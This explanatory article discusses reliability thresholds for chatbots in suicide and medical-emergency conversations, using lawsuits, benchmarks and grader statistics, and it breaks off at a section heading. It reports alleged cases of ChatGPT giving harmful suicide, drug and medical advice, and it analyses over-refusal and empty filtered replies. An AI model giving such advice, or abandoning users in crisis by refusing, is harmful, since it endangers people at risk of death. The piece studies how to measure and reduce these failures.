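# Setting minimum reliability thresholds for AI in conversations where one failure can be irreversible

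## What a reliability threshold is and what irreversible harm changes

A reliability threshold is the lowest success rate, or the highest failure rate, at which people may use a system for a stated purpose. Engineers set such limits for aircraft parts, and laboratories set them for medical tests. The question of where to set them also arises for chatbots, because people now bring them conversations in which a single wrong answer can contribute to a death. Some users are thinking about suicide, some describe symptoms and want to know how urgently they need care (which clinicians call triage), and some ask about a dangerous dose or a poison. A developer that lets a chatbot answer any of them has accepted some failure rate, even if nobody has written it down.

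### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 26 August that year. OpenAI disputes the allegations in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). The parents say that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but still supplied harmful information. They say it recognised a medical emergency when he uploaded photographs of injuries, but continued the conversation. They also allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping it.

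OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its lawyers told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They added that he had told ChatGPT about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted selected portions of his chats that need more context. A California court has since joined the case to others in a single proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 2026 the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and liability was still undecided.

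The two accounts conflict over the cause, but the facts each side stresses could both be true. A system can refer someone to help a hundred times and still give that person a dangerous answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, described this pattern without naming the case. It said ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that breaks its safeguards.

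Lawsuits over medical advice make similar claims. Sam Nelson was 19 when he died of an overdose in 2025. His mother and stepfather allege that ChatGPT told him two substances were safe to take together, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for the symptoms that preceded it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI replied in both cases that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

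Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the main charge is unfounded claims of safety, and their examples of harm include suicide and dangerous medical advice. Whether such a claim is unfounded depends partly on how often a "safe" system may fail, and the field has not agreed on a rate. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that experts who met in March 2026 still lacked shared definitions and common benchmarks.

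### The basic terms, on an invented service

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot service handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. Of these, 1,500 are crisis conversations, in which the user faces a risk of death or grave harm, whether or not they say so plainly. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are crisis conversations, here 0.15%. The service and all its figures are invented, although OpenAI has published the same percentage for its weekly users rather than for conversations.

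Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure when the base rate is this low. A program that treated every conversation as ordinary would be right 99.85% of the time but miss all 1,500 crises.

A missed crisis, or false negative, is a crisis conversation that the system does not recognise or does not act on. A failure to act is easier to overlook. In a test scenario about asthma, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool, identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Mpathic, a company that consults for AI laboratories, ran six models through role plays that clinicians had designed. The models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but did worse when the signs were subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health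 cues*.

A false alarm, or false positive, is a conversation that the system wrongly treats as a crisis. For example, a student might ask for national suicide statistics and get only a hotline number.

These labels impose a cutoff on something continuous. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that suicidal risk runs from a passive wish to be dead through planning to an attempt, and people can move in either direction within one conversation. Two testers who set the cutoff in different places will report different failure rates for the same system.

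Even with the threshold fixed, testers can't observe the true failure rate directly, so they estimate it from a sample of conversations. Suppose the invented service fails in 20 of 1,000 test conversations in which the user is in crisis. The observed rate is 2%, but another 1,000 conversations would probably give a slightly different count. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. Here, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

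The top of the range matters most for safety, so testers often calculate it alone. This upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible given the results. At 95% confidence, it is about 2.9% in this example, slightly below the two-sided range's top of 3.1%, because the whole 5% allowance for error now lies on one side. If the threshold were a 2.5% failure rate, the service would pass on its observed rate but fail on the upper bound. The upper bound is the safer figure to use when the harm is irreversible.

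### What irreversibility changes

Most software failures can be corrected. If a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price, the shop can refund the difference, and the customer loses little. An average success rate is an adequate measure in that setting because good outcomes can offset bad ones.

If a chatbot gives someone a hundred good referrals and then a dangerous answer that contributes to a death, neither the referrals nor anything the system gets right afterwards can repair the harm. Good conversations with other users are a real benefit and should count in deciding whether to offer the service at all, but they don't help the person who died. A threshold therefore has to limit such failures directly, because a system can have high average performance and still produce them.

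Irreversible harm also rules out correction. A company can write to a customer about an ordinary mistake, but it often doesn't know that it missed a crisis, because a user who stops replying may have called a friend, fallen asleep or died. When Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed the main AI companies in early 2026, they knew of none that passed self-harm conversations to direct human support rather than referring the user elsewhere. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised a feature that would partly help, by letting adults name a trusted contact to receive notifications.

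Technical fixes may protect future users, but they don't help people who have already been harmed. In response to the Nelson suit, OpenAI said the version he used is no longer available to the public. It has also retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the lawsuits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

It also becomes hard to defend the usual way of improving software, which is to release a product, watch where it fails and fix those failures. At a 2% failure rate, the hypothetical service would miss 30 crises a month, so people in danger would get a bad response 360 times in a year. This is a strong reason to require evidence from simulated conversations before release, and to treat an untested system as one that has not met the threshold.

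Refusing to answer can also end in a user's death. A chatbot that cuts off a conversation may abandon the user in a moment of crisis, which Saltz and Leibowicz count as a possible harm in itself. They add that, by some estimates, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. A developer that blocks these conversations therefore has to ask where the users will go instead.

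### A missed crisis is a raised risk

Most missed crises do not end in death. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who put the number of suicides at three or four for every hundred people at high risk, over a couple of years. Some of those people would die whatever a chatbot answered, and most would live. The harm that a failure does is the difference it makes to the odds:

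expected extra deaths = missed crises × (risk of death after a missed crisis − risk of death after an adequate response)

If, for illustration, the risk of death were 4% after a missed crisis and 3% after an adequate response, the invented service's 360 missed crises a year would lead to an expected 3.6 extra deaths a year (360 × 0.01). The real difference for chatbots is unknown, and Litman's figure describes people at high risk in general, not chatbot users. In a medical emergency, the risk can be much higher and the time to act much shorter. A large pulmonary embolism, for example, can kill within hours.

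On these assumptions, about 99 in every 100 missed crises cause no extra death, so counting deaths is a poor way to find failures. Nearly all failures pass without a lawsuit or a news report, and a developer that waits for a death before looking will have missed many crises by then. The threshold therefore has to apply to missed crises rather than to deaths.

### Four bases for a threshold

People who set a threshold usually start from one of four bases:

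- Under a rule of no failures at all, a single missed crisis disqualifies the system.
- Under parity with human helpers, the system may fail about as often as the counsellor, nurse or poison specialist whom the user might otherwise have reached.
- A fixed rate is a number that someone names in advance, for example a success rate of at least 95% in crisis conversations.
- "As low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law, obliges an operator to go on reducing failures until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

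### Why "no failures" cannot be the pass mark

A system could satisfy the strictest rule only by never making an error or by never answering, and neither is feasible. The rule is still appealing because nobody wants to tell a family that their child's death fell within an acceptable error rate.

Even a low failure rate makes errors likely at scale. The same model can answer the same prompt differently, as Axios notes, so one good response does not guarantee the next. Some users never mention the danger they are in, and clinicians miss such people too. If each crisis conversation has a probability p of failure, and failures are independent, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, far lower than the 2% used above, the invented service, with 18,000 crisis conversations a year, has about a 17% chance of going a year without missing a crisis.

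A system cannot satisfy the rule by refusing to answer. To refuse only the crisis conversations, it would first have to recognise them, and it can fail to do so. It could be certain of catching them all only by treating every conversation as a crisis, which would cause 998,500 false alarms a month. Even then, a user in danger who receives a refusal and a phone number may not have received adequate help.

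A finite test also cannot show that a system never fails. Mpathic's suicide benchmark consisted of 300 role plays. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still get through 300 such conversations without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. A clean result would therefore put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1%, which on the invented service would mean up to 15 missed crises a month. A clean run of 3,000 conversations would lower the bound to about 0.1%, or up to 1.5 missed crises a month, but no test is long enough to lower it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model stays the same afterwards, but developers update their models constantly.

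Zero failures can still be the aim, in the sense that every missed crisis deserves an investigation. But requiring zero failures would rule out every chatbot that answers people in crisis, and every human crisis line too.

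## Defining a failure and grading it consistently

A developer that accepts some failures has to define what counts as a failure. Testers who agree that a user is in crisis may still grade the same reply differently. One may pass it because it contains nothing dangerous, while another may fail it because it doesn't give the user anyone to call.

### Four ways to fail

A chatbot can fail a person in crisis in four main ways:

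- It gives harmful help, such as information about a method of suicide or encouragement to go ahead.
- It misses the signs of danger and answers as if the conversation were ordinary.
- It recognises the danger but does not direct the user to anyone who can help.
- It refuses to answer, or withdraws, when the user needed a reply.

An AI can miss a crisis by failing to recognise it or by recognising it and failing to act, and developers have to fix these failures differently. In Mount Sinai's asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs but still advised waiting, so better detection would not have helped.

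Refusals are easy to overlook because many safety tests record them as successes. If a test checks only for harmful output, a model that outputs nothing gets full marks. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance the AI company wrote for a $5 million research grant programme, asks researchers to measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and lists measuring only one as a common fault. Over-caution also has drawbacks for users who were never in danger, but a refusal in a crisis conversation fails a person at risk.

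*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) codes 16 behaviours separately because one reply can be both good and bad. Some of the behaviours are active harms, such as romanticising suicide, and others are protective, such as offering a crisis line. A reply that gives a helpline number and then describes death as peaceful can receive both codes, whereas in a single grade one would have to offset the other.

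### Why one pass rate misleads

Suppose two versions of the invented service each fail in 20 of 1,000 test conversations with users in crisis. Version A offers a hotline but leaves out a necessary safety step in 18 of those conversations, and overlooks the crisis in the other 2. Version B overlooks the crisis in 12 and gives dangerous information about an overdose in 8. Both versions pass 98% of the time, but with 1,500 crisis conversations a month, version B would give dangerous overdose information roughly 12 times.

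Companies often publish results as compliance rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them. The figure also doesn't show how bad those replies were, since a reply can fall short of a company's guidelines by omitting a helpline number or by describing a method of self-harm or suicide.

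A severity scale sorts failures by what the reply did and gives each level its own limit. It has to rest on the reply, because testers seldom learn what happened to the user. For the invented service, a scale might look like this:

| Level | What the reply does | Highest acceptable rate | Most allowed in 1,500 crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Adds to the danger, for example by giving information about a method or telling someone with an emergency to stay at home | 0.1% | 1.5 |
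| Severe | Leaves the user in danger without help: overlooks the crisis, offers no route to a person, refuses or falls silent | 1% | 15 |
| Moderate | Offers some help, but too general or incomplete for the situation | 5% | 75 |
| Minor | Gives adequate help clumsily, for example by repeating itself | 20% | 300 |

These limits are placeholders, but they already separate the two versions. Version B exceeds both the critical limit (0.8% against 0.1%) and the severe one (1.2% against 1%). Version A's observed rates are within every limit, but 1,000 conversations without a critical failure are too few to establish that it meets the critical limit, because a true rate as high as 0.3% is still plausible. Anthropic suggests, as a rough guide, at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns. If none of 100 items produced a critical failure, a rate as high as about 3% would still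 be plausible, which is far above the critical limit.

When a reply has several faults, the worst one should decide its level. Otherwise a warm tone could make up for a lethal instruction. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with teenagers, applies a similar idea to some of its 22 criteria. Graders can give a partial mark on whether the chatbot got a teenager to immediate help, but only a pass or a fail on whether it helped to plan or hide an attempt.

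The severity of a failure also depends on the user's situation. Leaving out the emergency number may be a moderate failure when someone mentions passing thoughts of death, but it is a severe one when someone has already taken an overdose.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

Incomplete help is now much more common than dangerous advice, judging by the largest recent test. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also finalised a list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply provides the US crisis line, 988. An AI model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more.

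The criteria cover seven dimensions: identifying the distress, compassion, de-escalation, actionable resources, disclaimers that the chatbot is not a clinician, avoiding moralising, and avoiding harmful content. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20, and a model's score is the percentage of the total weight it earns. The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Reference replies, which clinicians finalised while they could see the criteria, scored 98.7%.

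Scores differ far more between dimensions than the overall scores suggest. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 70.3% on resources and 46.0% on de-escalation (giving practical steps to reduce distress).

Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource action that the clinicians had specified. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

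Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. In 8%, including the 5.5% that offered none, no route was adequate to the risk the user had expressed. Multiplying the two rates (0.353 × 0.08) suggests that roughly 3% of recognised crises ended without an adequate route. A tester could therefore report a failure rate of 35% or 3% from the same replies, depending on whether a failure means missing a specified action or leaving the user without adequate help. If a pass required meeting every criterion on the list, the median model would fail almost 98% of the time.

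Models scored 74.2% on conversations with a single user message and 68.5% on those with several (nearly always three). Models may get worse as a conversation goes on, or the longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding criteria. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Empty replies scored zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. Agitation seemed to trigger the filter more than danger did. Replies were empty in 34.2% of attempts at conversations classed as escalating, but in 0.8% of attempts at those about planning a suicide.

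The next version, Fable 5.1, scored higher overall (71.6% against 69.4%) but lower on the conversations that both versions answered (72.6% against 74.9%). The newer model left fewer conversations unanswered but gave somewhat worse replies, and the overall score reflected only the net gain.

### Turning a definition into questions

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test from Spring Health, a US mental health company. First, an AI model plays users talking to the chatbot being tested, following 100 written personas, 90 with some level of suicide risk and 10 with none. A second AI model then grades each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of an AI. Finally, the program adds up the ratings for each dimension.

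The grader answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no questions about a particular fault, starting with the most serious faults. As soon as it finds a fault, it rates that dimension "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and moves on to the next dimension. It can give a rating of "best practice" only after checking every question and finding no fault, and it marks a dimension "not relevant" where no risk was present. The developer can see which fault caused each bad rating. The result is a table of 20 numbers with no overall score, which Belli and colleagues concede makes models harder to compare.

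People can apply these questions fairly consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the AI grader's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

These figures are not percentages. They are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

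alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The clinicians' alpha can be calculated from the counts that Bentley and colleagues published. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. If they had assigned the four ratings at random, in the same proportions, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time. Dividing the first unrounded rate by the second gives 0.235. Alpha is 1 minus this ratio, or 0.765, which rounds to 0.77.

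Alpha pools all the ratings, so a good score can hide serious errors at the level that matters most. In 63 of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues also tried four AI models as graders, and these caught only 77% to 85% of the replies that a majority of the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. All the clinicians worked for the company that built the test, and an outside panel might agree less.

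### Where experts disagree

Psychiatrists who used broader scales agreed much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, a Stanford-led study presented at the FAccT conference, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four AI models. After spending 90 minutes practising and discussing the scales together, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy and clarity about the limits of an AI.

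The raters' agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than differences between raters. Researchers usually treat values below 0.40 as poor.

Disagreement among experts also varied modestly by topic, and it was greatest on some of the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues measured it by mean absolute deviation, in points on the five-point scale. It was highest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564), and lowest for ADHD (0.461).

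Averaging helps when raters make random mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. These psychiatrists disagreed because they judged replies by different principles. The first mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and the second whether it would lead the person to seek help. The third stressed cultural context and wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. On the factor covering an AI's limits, the third psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2. In 96% of the cases where the first psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the third gave it a 2, so averaging their scores produces a 3 that neither would have chosen.

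Adding raters would make the average more precise, but it would still depend on how many raters with each view the tester happened to recruit. The researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and the responses split almost evenly, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how common such disagreement is, but OpenAI found something similar on a larger scale. Its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Those figures don't correct for chance. If each clinician called half the replies undesirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% raw agreement would correspond to only 0.48 on a scale that corrects for it.

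Graders disagree less when the questions are more specific. When the clinicians who checked DistressBench marked individual criteria, their agreement was 0.64 on another chance-corrected scale. It was about 0.03 when they judged how safe each reply in those conversations was overall. Even on the specific criteria, they often split over whether a reply had identified the distress. Rein and colleagues attribute this to their own instructions, which did not specify whether the reply had to name the danger or could show recognition by acting on it. Clearer instructions would probably resolve this disagreement.

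Psychiatrists and benchmarks differ on whether a chatbot should remind a suicidal user that it is an AI, and grading instructions cannot settle the question. The strictest of the Stanford psychiatrists marked down nearly every reply that lacked a reminder. VERA-MH treats the omission as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, and DistressBench gives disclaimers about 5% of the total weight. Whoever defines failure has to choose among these positions and should state the choice.

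A tester can also report a separate failure rate for each standard. Suppose the invented service failed 1% of the time when judged on avoiding harm and 4% when judged on getting people to seek help. The average, 2.5%, would describe neither, and the developer would have to state which standard its limit applies to. Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating expert disagreement about a reply as a warning that should lead to more cautious behaviour or human review.

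Sometimes there is no accepted standard. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots reply once a user with suicidal thoughts has turned down a suggestion to seek help. The researchers held that no single reply is correct at that point, so they counted behaviours, such as dropping the referral, without marking them right or wrong. These counts are useful evidence, but a developer can't use them to set a threshold until someone decides which behaviours are failures.

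### When the grader makes mistakes

Graders can make mistakes even when failure is clearly defined. Developers need thousands of graded conversations, and they increasingly use AI graders because clinicians are slow and expensive. If failures are rare, even a low rate of grading errors can produce more wrong grades than there are real failures.

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of good answers (its specificity). In 10,000 test conversations, the grader catches 90 of the 100 real failures but also wrongly fails 297 of the 9,900 good answers. It therefore reports 387 failures, a rate of 3.87%, and more than three-quarters of them are actually good answers.

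With this grader, even a perfect system would appear to fail 3% of the time, so it could never meet a 2.5% limit. These errors matter most when the acceptable failure rate is very low, as it must be when harm is irreversible. They would hardly matter if failures were common, since a true rate of 20% would be measured as 20.4%.

Real graders can be worse. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" in about 6% of the comparisons where a clinician had given one of the two better ratings. A grader that wrongly failed 6% of good answers and caught 80% of failures would report a true failure rate of 1% as nearly 7%. A grader can also be too lenient. If it never failed a good answer but caught only 77% of failures, it would report the same true rate as 0.77%.

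If the tester knows the grader's error rates, a formula can correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected failure rate is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0087 ÷ 0.87, which gives 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the observed rate as the share of answers that are failures the grader catches plus the share that are good answers it wrongly fails. Solving that equation for the true rate gives the formula.

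Testers have to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample that people have also marked, so the estimates are uncertain. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 answers are good and the grader fails 30 of them. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. The system's corrected failure rate would be 2.1% if the grader's true error rate were 2%, and slightly below zero, which is impossible, if it were 4%. A thousand hand-marked answers are therefore too few to show whether this system meets a 1% limit.

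The correction also becomes less precise as the grader gets weaker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately and notes that its variance grows with 1 ÷ J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Halving J makes the variance four times as large. If the grader does no better than chance, J is zero and the correction can't be calculated.

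A grader's error rates may not carry over from one chatbot to another. The AI grader in the VERA-MH study agreed with clinicians at 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but at 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. A grader's sensitivity is also measured against experts' judgement of the right answer, so any correction based on it reflects disagreement among those experts.

It is often more practical to have people review every conversation that the AI grader marks as a failure. In the example, they would read 387 conversations and keep the 90 real failures. Finding the 10 that the grader missed is much harder, because they are among 9,613 passes and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

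Anthropic advises testers to check AI graders against human experts, publish the level of agreement, consider grading with a different model from those being tested, and read some of the transcripts themselves. When Rein and colleagues regraded the replies with three different AI graders, the models' ranking barely changed, but the median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. A change of grader that has little effect on a ranking could still move a system across a reliability threshold.

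An AI grader also needs to be given the criteria. Rein and colleagues showed models their own failed replies beside replies that met the criterion. The models usually preferred their own, although most could pick out the better reply once they saw the criterion. A grader told only to judge whether a reply is safe may therefore pass replies with the same omissions it would make itself.

### What a usable definition states

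Two people who have never met should be able to take the definition, mark the same conversation and reach the same result. To make that possible, it has to state:

- which signs make a conversation a crisis, including indirect ones
- what a reply must contain and must not contain, as yes-or-no questions, with a severity level for each fault
- which replies count. Rein and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation. Giving credit for anything helpful in an earlier reply would have marked another 13.5% of criteria as met. Harmful content should count wherever it appears
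- how to mark silence, refusals and error messages
- whose clinical standard the definition follows, and where experts still dispute it
- who or what does the grading, how many failures at each level the grader catches and how many good answers it wrongly fails.

Part of the invented service's rule for a severe failure might read: "The user has shown a sign of danger to life, and the chatbot's last reply gives no specific way to reach a person who can help. An empty reply, a refusal or an error message counts as a failure." Some clinicians would want a stricter rule, but two graders could apply this one and usually agree.

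## Choosing what to count: messages, conversations, users or the whole population

Once testers agree on what a failure is, they still have to decide how to count failures. They can divide the number of failures by the number of replies, conversations or users, or add up the failures across everyone who uses the service. The choice can greatly change the result. For example, a chatbot that fails in one reply in 1,000 may, over a year, fail at least once for a third of the people who turn to it most often in a crisis.

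### Four units and how to convert between them

- A rate per message is the share of replies that are failures. It helps engineers find a fault, but dozens of harmless replies in a long conversation can dilute one dangerous answer.
- A rate per conversation is the share of crisis conversations that contain a failure. The placeholder limits in the severity scale use this unit.
- A rate per user is the share of people at risk whom the chatbot fails at least once in a given period.
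- A population count is the number of failures among all users in that period.

Suppose each crisis conversation on the invented service contains 20 replies, and a conversation fails if any reply in it fails. If each reply fails with probability q, independently of the others, the conversation fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)²⁰. When q is 0.1%, about 2% of conversations fail, the same rate as in the earlier examples. To reduce that rate to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut failures to about one reply in 20,000.

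The same reasoning converts a failure rate per conversation into one per user. If a user has n crisis conversations and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a user with 20 such conversations has an 18% chance of at least one failure.

For a population, the expected number of failures is N × p, where N is the number of crisis conversations. This formula holds even when failures are not independent, because expected values add up either way. The invented service has 1,500 crisis conversations a month:

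| Success rate per crisis conversation | Failed conversations a month | Failed conversations a year | Chance that a user with 20 crisis conversations meets at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75 | 900 | 64% |
| 98% | 30 | 360 | 33% |
| 99% | 15 | 180 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 1.5 | 18 | 2% |

Users also differ in how often they are in crisis. Suppose the service's 18,000 crisis conversations a year come from 5,000 people who have two each and 400 who have 20 each. At a 1% failure rate, the chatbot would fail about 172 of these 5,400 people (3.2%) at least once. The 400 frequent users are 7% of the group but would make up 42% of the people it failed.

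### Why failures on one user cluster

The formula for users assumes that conversations are independent, but repeated conversations between one person and the same model are not. The person probably describes the danger in similar ways each time, so if the chatbot overlooks a hint on Monday, it will probably overlook it again on Thursday.

Failures also cluster within a conversation. Anthropic tests this by having its Claude models continue real conversations from the middle, including some that older models had handled badly. Anthropic says a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

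The average failure rate can be misleading when failures cluster among certain users. Suppose the chatbot fails in 10% of conversations with one-tenth of its users, perhaps because they hint at danger rather than naming it, and never fails the rest. The average is still 1%. Among people who have 20 crisis conversations, it would fail 8.8% at least once, about half of what the formula predicts, but it would fail 88% of those in the badly served tenth at least once.

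If an AI fails in 1% of conversations and each user has 20, the failures could affect anywhere from 1% of users (if it fails them every time) to 20% (if it fails each of them once). The share depends on how the failures cluster, so a developer has to measure the rate per user directly, for example by running many conversations with the same simulated person.

### OpenAI's figures on real traffic

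The main published figures on real use are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicide risk. In a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of all messages. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

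The message share is lower, even though its definition is broader, because one message is enough to put a user in the weekly count, and that user may also send many ordinary ones. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, 2025), so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. If the average user sent 20 messages a week, an invented figure, 0.05% of messages would be 8 million, a larger number despite the smaller percentage.

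By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share at risk was still 0.15%, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week. The weekly share doesn't determine the yearly share, which could range from 0.15%, if the same people were at risk every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they were different people each week.

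None of these figures can be combined with OpenAI's test results to estimate how many people ChatGPT fails. On the company's deliberately hard test, the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of cases, up from 77% before the update. It would be invalid to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 a week, because OpenAI warns that error rates on the test do not represent ordinary traffic, and because the 9% is a share of test cases rather than of people.

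OpenAI also estimated that the rate of replies falling short of its guidelines on self-harm and suicide dropped by 65% as it rolled out the new model and other safeguards. It didn't publish the rate itself, so the drop could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the number of people affected would differ a hundredfold.

The same model can score differently when the test changes. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable outputs on a test of self-harm intent rose from 87.4% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93.3% for the October version. In results OpenAI published with GPT-5.1 the following month, both versions scored 89.3% on a category with the same name.

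The October figures also covered long conversations, where OpenAI had previously admitted that its safeguards could weaken. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, which it again chose for their likelihood of failure. It did not specify whether that meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If each reply had a 95% chance of success and failures were independent, a conversation with 40 replies would have only a 13% chance of containing no failures.

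### Risk that emerges across conversations

A user might tell an AI in one conversation that they want to die and, a day later, ask an ordinary-looking question about a medicine in another. A grader who read only the second conversation could reasonably pass a plain factual answer, and would need to have read the first to recognise it as a failure.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could affect every later conversation that draws on it, so the notes can prevent some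 failures while causing others to cluster.

OpenAI reported that safe responses in deliberately hard suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI again gave no absolute rates. If these figures are relative increases in the share of safe responses, that share was at most 67% in long conversations and 72% across conversations before the update, because it cannot exceed 100% afterwards.

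In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe scenarios where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes mental health tests with simulated users. These tests can follow a conversation as it develops.

### How the unit changes Anthropic's scores

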